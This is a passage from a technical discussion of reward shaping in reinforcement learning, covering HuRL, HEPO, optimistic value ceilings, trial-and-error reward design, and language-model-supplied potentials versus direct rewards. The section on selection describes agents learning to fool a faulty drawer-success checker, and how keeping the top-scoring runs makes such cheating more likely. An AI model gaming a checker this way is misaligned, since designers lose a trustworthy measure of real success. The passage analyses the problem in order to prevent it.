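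Even a perfect potential may not help much. With Φ = V*, the agent could act optimally by maximising the shaped reward of the next step alone. But Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a standard algorithm does not exploit this shortcut. It still tries to estimate the effects of each action hundreds of steps ahead. Their method, HuRL, therefore shortens the agent's horizon. It changes the reward and the discount factor to

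r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s′) and λγ,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on Φ for everything beyond that. At λ = 1 it faces the original task. Apart from a potential-based term, this is the same change that the World Potential Model makes with its constant ρ. HuRL, however, gradually raises λ during training, so that the influence of a wrong Φ can fade.

Cheng and colleagues also bound the damage while λ is below 1. If Φ differs from V* by at most ε in every state, apart from a constant offset, relying on it costs at most

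ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

in return. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is about 35ε, on a scale where returns can reach 100. This is a worst case, but it shows why a signal strong enough to speed up learning can also do harm.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a simulated arm had to reach a target and got −1 on every step until it did. The potential was based on minus 100 times the distance to the target. HuRL soon reached the best possible performance, while the agents with potential-based shaping and with no shaping struggled. In four other robot tasks with more frequent rewards, potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. Each setting was run 30 times, but the comparison favours HuRL because Cheng and colleagues tuned the schedule for λ in each task and do not describe tuning the potential's scale. They suggest that the change in scale hurt the learning algorithm.

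### Which errors in a score are worst

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyse when a rough guess at the value function reduces the experience an agent needs. Their guess Ṽ must satisfy

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

for every state and some fixed number β. They add it to an algorithm that explores by giving rarely tried actions the benefit of the doubt. The guess scales the exploration bonuses and puts a ceiling of βṼ(s) on each value estimate. This isn't potential-based shaping, but it shows what information in a score saves time.

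Suppose the starting state is worth 50 and the guessed value of a side corridor is 10. With β = 1.5, the corridor can be worth at most 15, so the agent soon stops exploring it and everything behind it. With β = 6, the limit is 60, which is more than 50, so the agent has to search the corridor. In tests with small mazes, the method saved a lot of exploration when the agent started between two corridors and only one led to the goal. It saved much less in a single corridor, because there was no wrong half to rule out. Very large values of β made learning slower. A language model that can identify which half of a building to search may therefore be more useful than one that scores every step along a single path.

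If the guess is zero anywhere on the only route to the goal, no β satisfies the condition, and the ceiling can permanently keep the agent from the goal. A potential with the same error would delay the agent, but the agent could still recover.

Gupta and colleagues thus need a guess that isn't too low, whereas Cheng and colleagues recommend one that isn't too high. They want some action in every state to satisfy

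r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] ≥ Φ(s),

so that the agent can always achieve at least the value the score indicates. A dead end with a score of 5 fails this test. The two recommendations fit different learners. An agent that explores optimistically soon corrects overrated states but may never test underrated ones. With HuRL's shortened horizon, the agent relies on the score for what lies further ahead, so it may keep choosing an overrated state until λ rises. Whether a cautious or a generous model makes the better potential therefore depends on the algorithm that uses it.

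### Keeping the optimum is not the same as doing better

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to policy invariance. A designer wants an agent that performs better after a realistic amount of training, and invariance doesn't promise this. Their method, HEPO, trains one policy on a hand-written reward h alone and a second one on

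(1 + α)r + h,

where r is the base reward. The weight α rises when the second policy does worse on the base reward than the first, and falls when it does better.

On 29 simulated robot tasks, potential-based shaping did no better than the base reward alone, while agents that received h directly did better. Lee and colleagues also recruited twelve graduate students to write rewards for opening a cabinet. They scaled the scores so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the benchmark's expert-written reward. The middle half of the runs averaged 0.00 with potential-based shaping, 0.44 with the students' rewards alone, and 0.94 with HEPO.

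The experiment by Lee and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that the guarantee of invariance rarely holds in practice. The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed, and their version of shaping, γhₜ₊₁ − hₜ, uses as its potential a reward h that depends on the agent's actions as well as the state. Without the correction that such potentials need, the shaping steers the agent away from the actions that h favours. The rewards were also not written to measure progress. The result is a good reason to redesign an ordinary reward function before using it as a potential, but it provides little evidence about functions designed as potentials.

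HEPO does not keep the guarantee and instead uses the measured base reward to limit the influence of h. If the success checker is faulty, HEPO gives more weight to the faulty reward whenever the second policy earns less of it than the other policy.

### Errors that enter through selection

Designers usually train several agents with different prompts, scales or potentials and keep the version that works best. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

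Keeping the highest-scoring of many runs can bring reward hacking back even if every run uses an exact potential. Suppose that fooling the drawer checker is hard to discover, so only 5% of runs learn to do it, and that those runs get the highest measured success rates. A designer who trains one agent has a 5% chance of getting one that cheats. If the designer trains 20 agents with different potentials and keeps the highest-scoring, the chance rises to 64%, and with 80 runs, as in a full Eureka search, to 98%. The exploit was already optimal, but limited training kept most agents from finding it. A potential that speeds up learning could make it easier to find.

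Booth and colleagues studied a different problem with selection, in a setting where the measure of success was correct. They asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was to keep the agent fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Each expert chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

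Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and whose final one was valid at least in the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate test of 5,196 reward functions, the performance ranking with γ = 0.99 was almost uncorrelated with the ranking with γ = 0.8 (a correlation of 0.07). Both results are for ordinary rewards, but potentials also depend on the set-up. The effect of a potential's offset varies with the learner's starting values, so a potential that won a comparison under one set-up may be a poor choice under another.

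*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, recommends testing the selected reward on task layouts and random seeds that were not used to select it. This reveals a reward that was selected by luck, but not the covered lens, because the same checker makes the same mistake on new seeds. To catch that, the designer needs a separate measure of success, such as people watching videos of the robot.

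### The case for a potential

The potential form suits the way people and models judge behaviour. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 83% of the experts chose rewards by asking how good each situation was, and 53% wrote a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. One expert assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and 1 to being neither. Under these rewards, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent kept collecting 0.3 without risking the walk to the food.

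The same four numbers would have been harmless as a potential. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at 0.3 gets a shaping reward of −0.003 per step, and eating is still the better choice under the base reward. A language model that rates progress or compares two images is also judging how good a state is, which is what a potential requires. A reward, by contrast, has to add up to the right total over a whole episode.

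With an exact potential and a sound base reward, a designer also doesn't need to know how large the model's errors are. The designer only needs to notice when learning is slow, and can then replace the potential or switch it off without changing which policies are best. A direct reward is safe only if its errors are small compared with the base reward over every loop the agent might find. The potential form is therefore the better choice where success is easy to verify but hard to reach, as in opening a simulated drawer or playing a game with a definite end.

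### The case for direct model rewards

Many goals, such as a kneeling pose, have no reliable success check, and a potential alone gives the agent no reason to pursue them. The same is true of anything the base reward leaves out. If the cleaning robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, adding a potential cannot make the bedroom or kitchen worth cleaning. A direct reward can make the robot clean those rooms and avoid breaking things on the way. For such goals, preventing the language model's judgments from changing the optimal policy also means discarding the only available information about what the designer wants.

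Direct rewards have also produced capable agents, as in *Motif* and Eureka, but errors in these rewards become part of the agent's goal. Skalse and colleagues expect that almost all learned rewards are hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking its behaviour before deployment.

A designer can also use both forms together, with a total reward of

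R + g + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where g contains the model's corrections to the goal and Φ its estimates of progress. The theorem then preserves the policies that are optimal for R + g. For the cleaning robot, g could be a single payment for each room the base reward omits, and Φ could guide the robot through the house. A mistake in Φ might slow the robot down, but only mistakes in R or g could change what it should do. People would then have a few payments per episode to check, instead of a score for every step.
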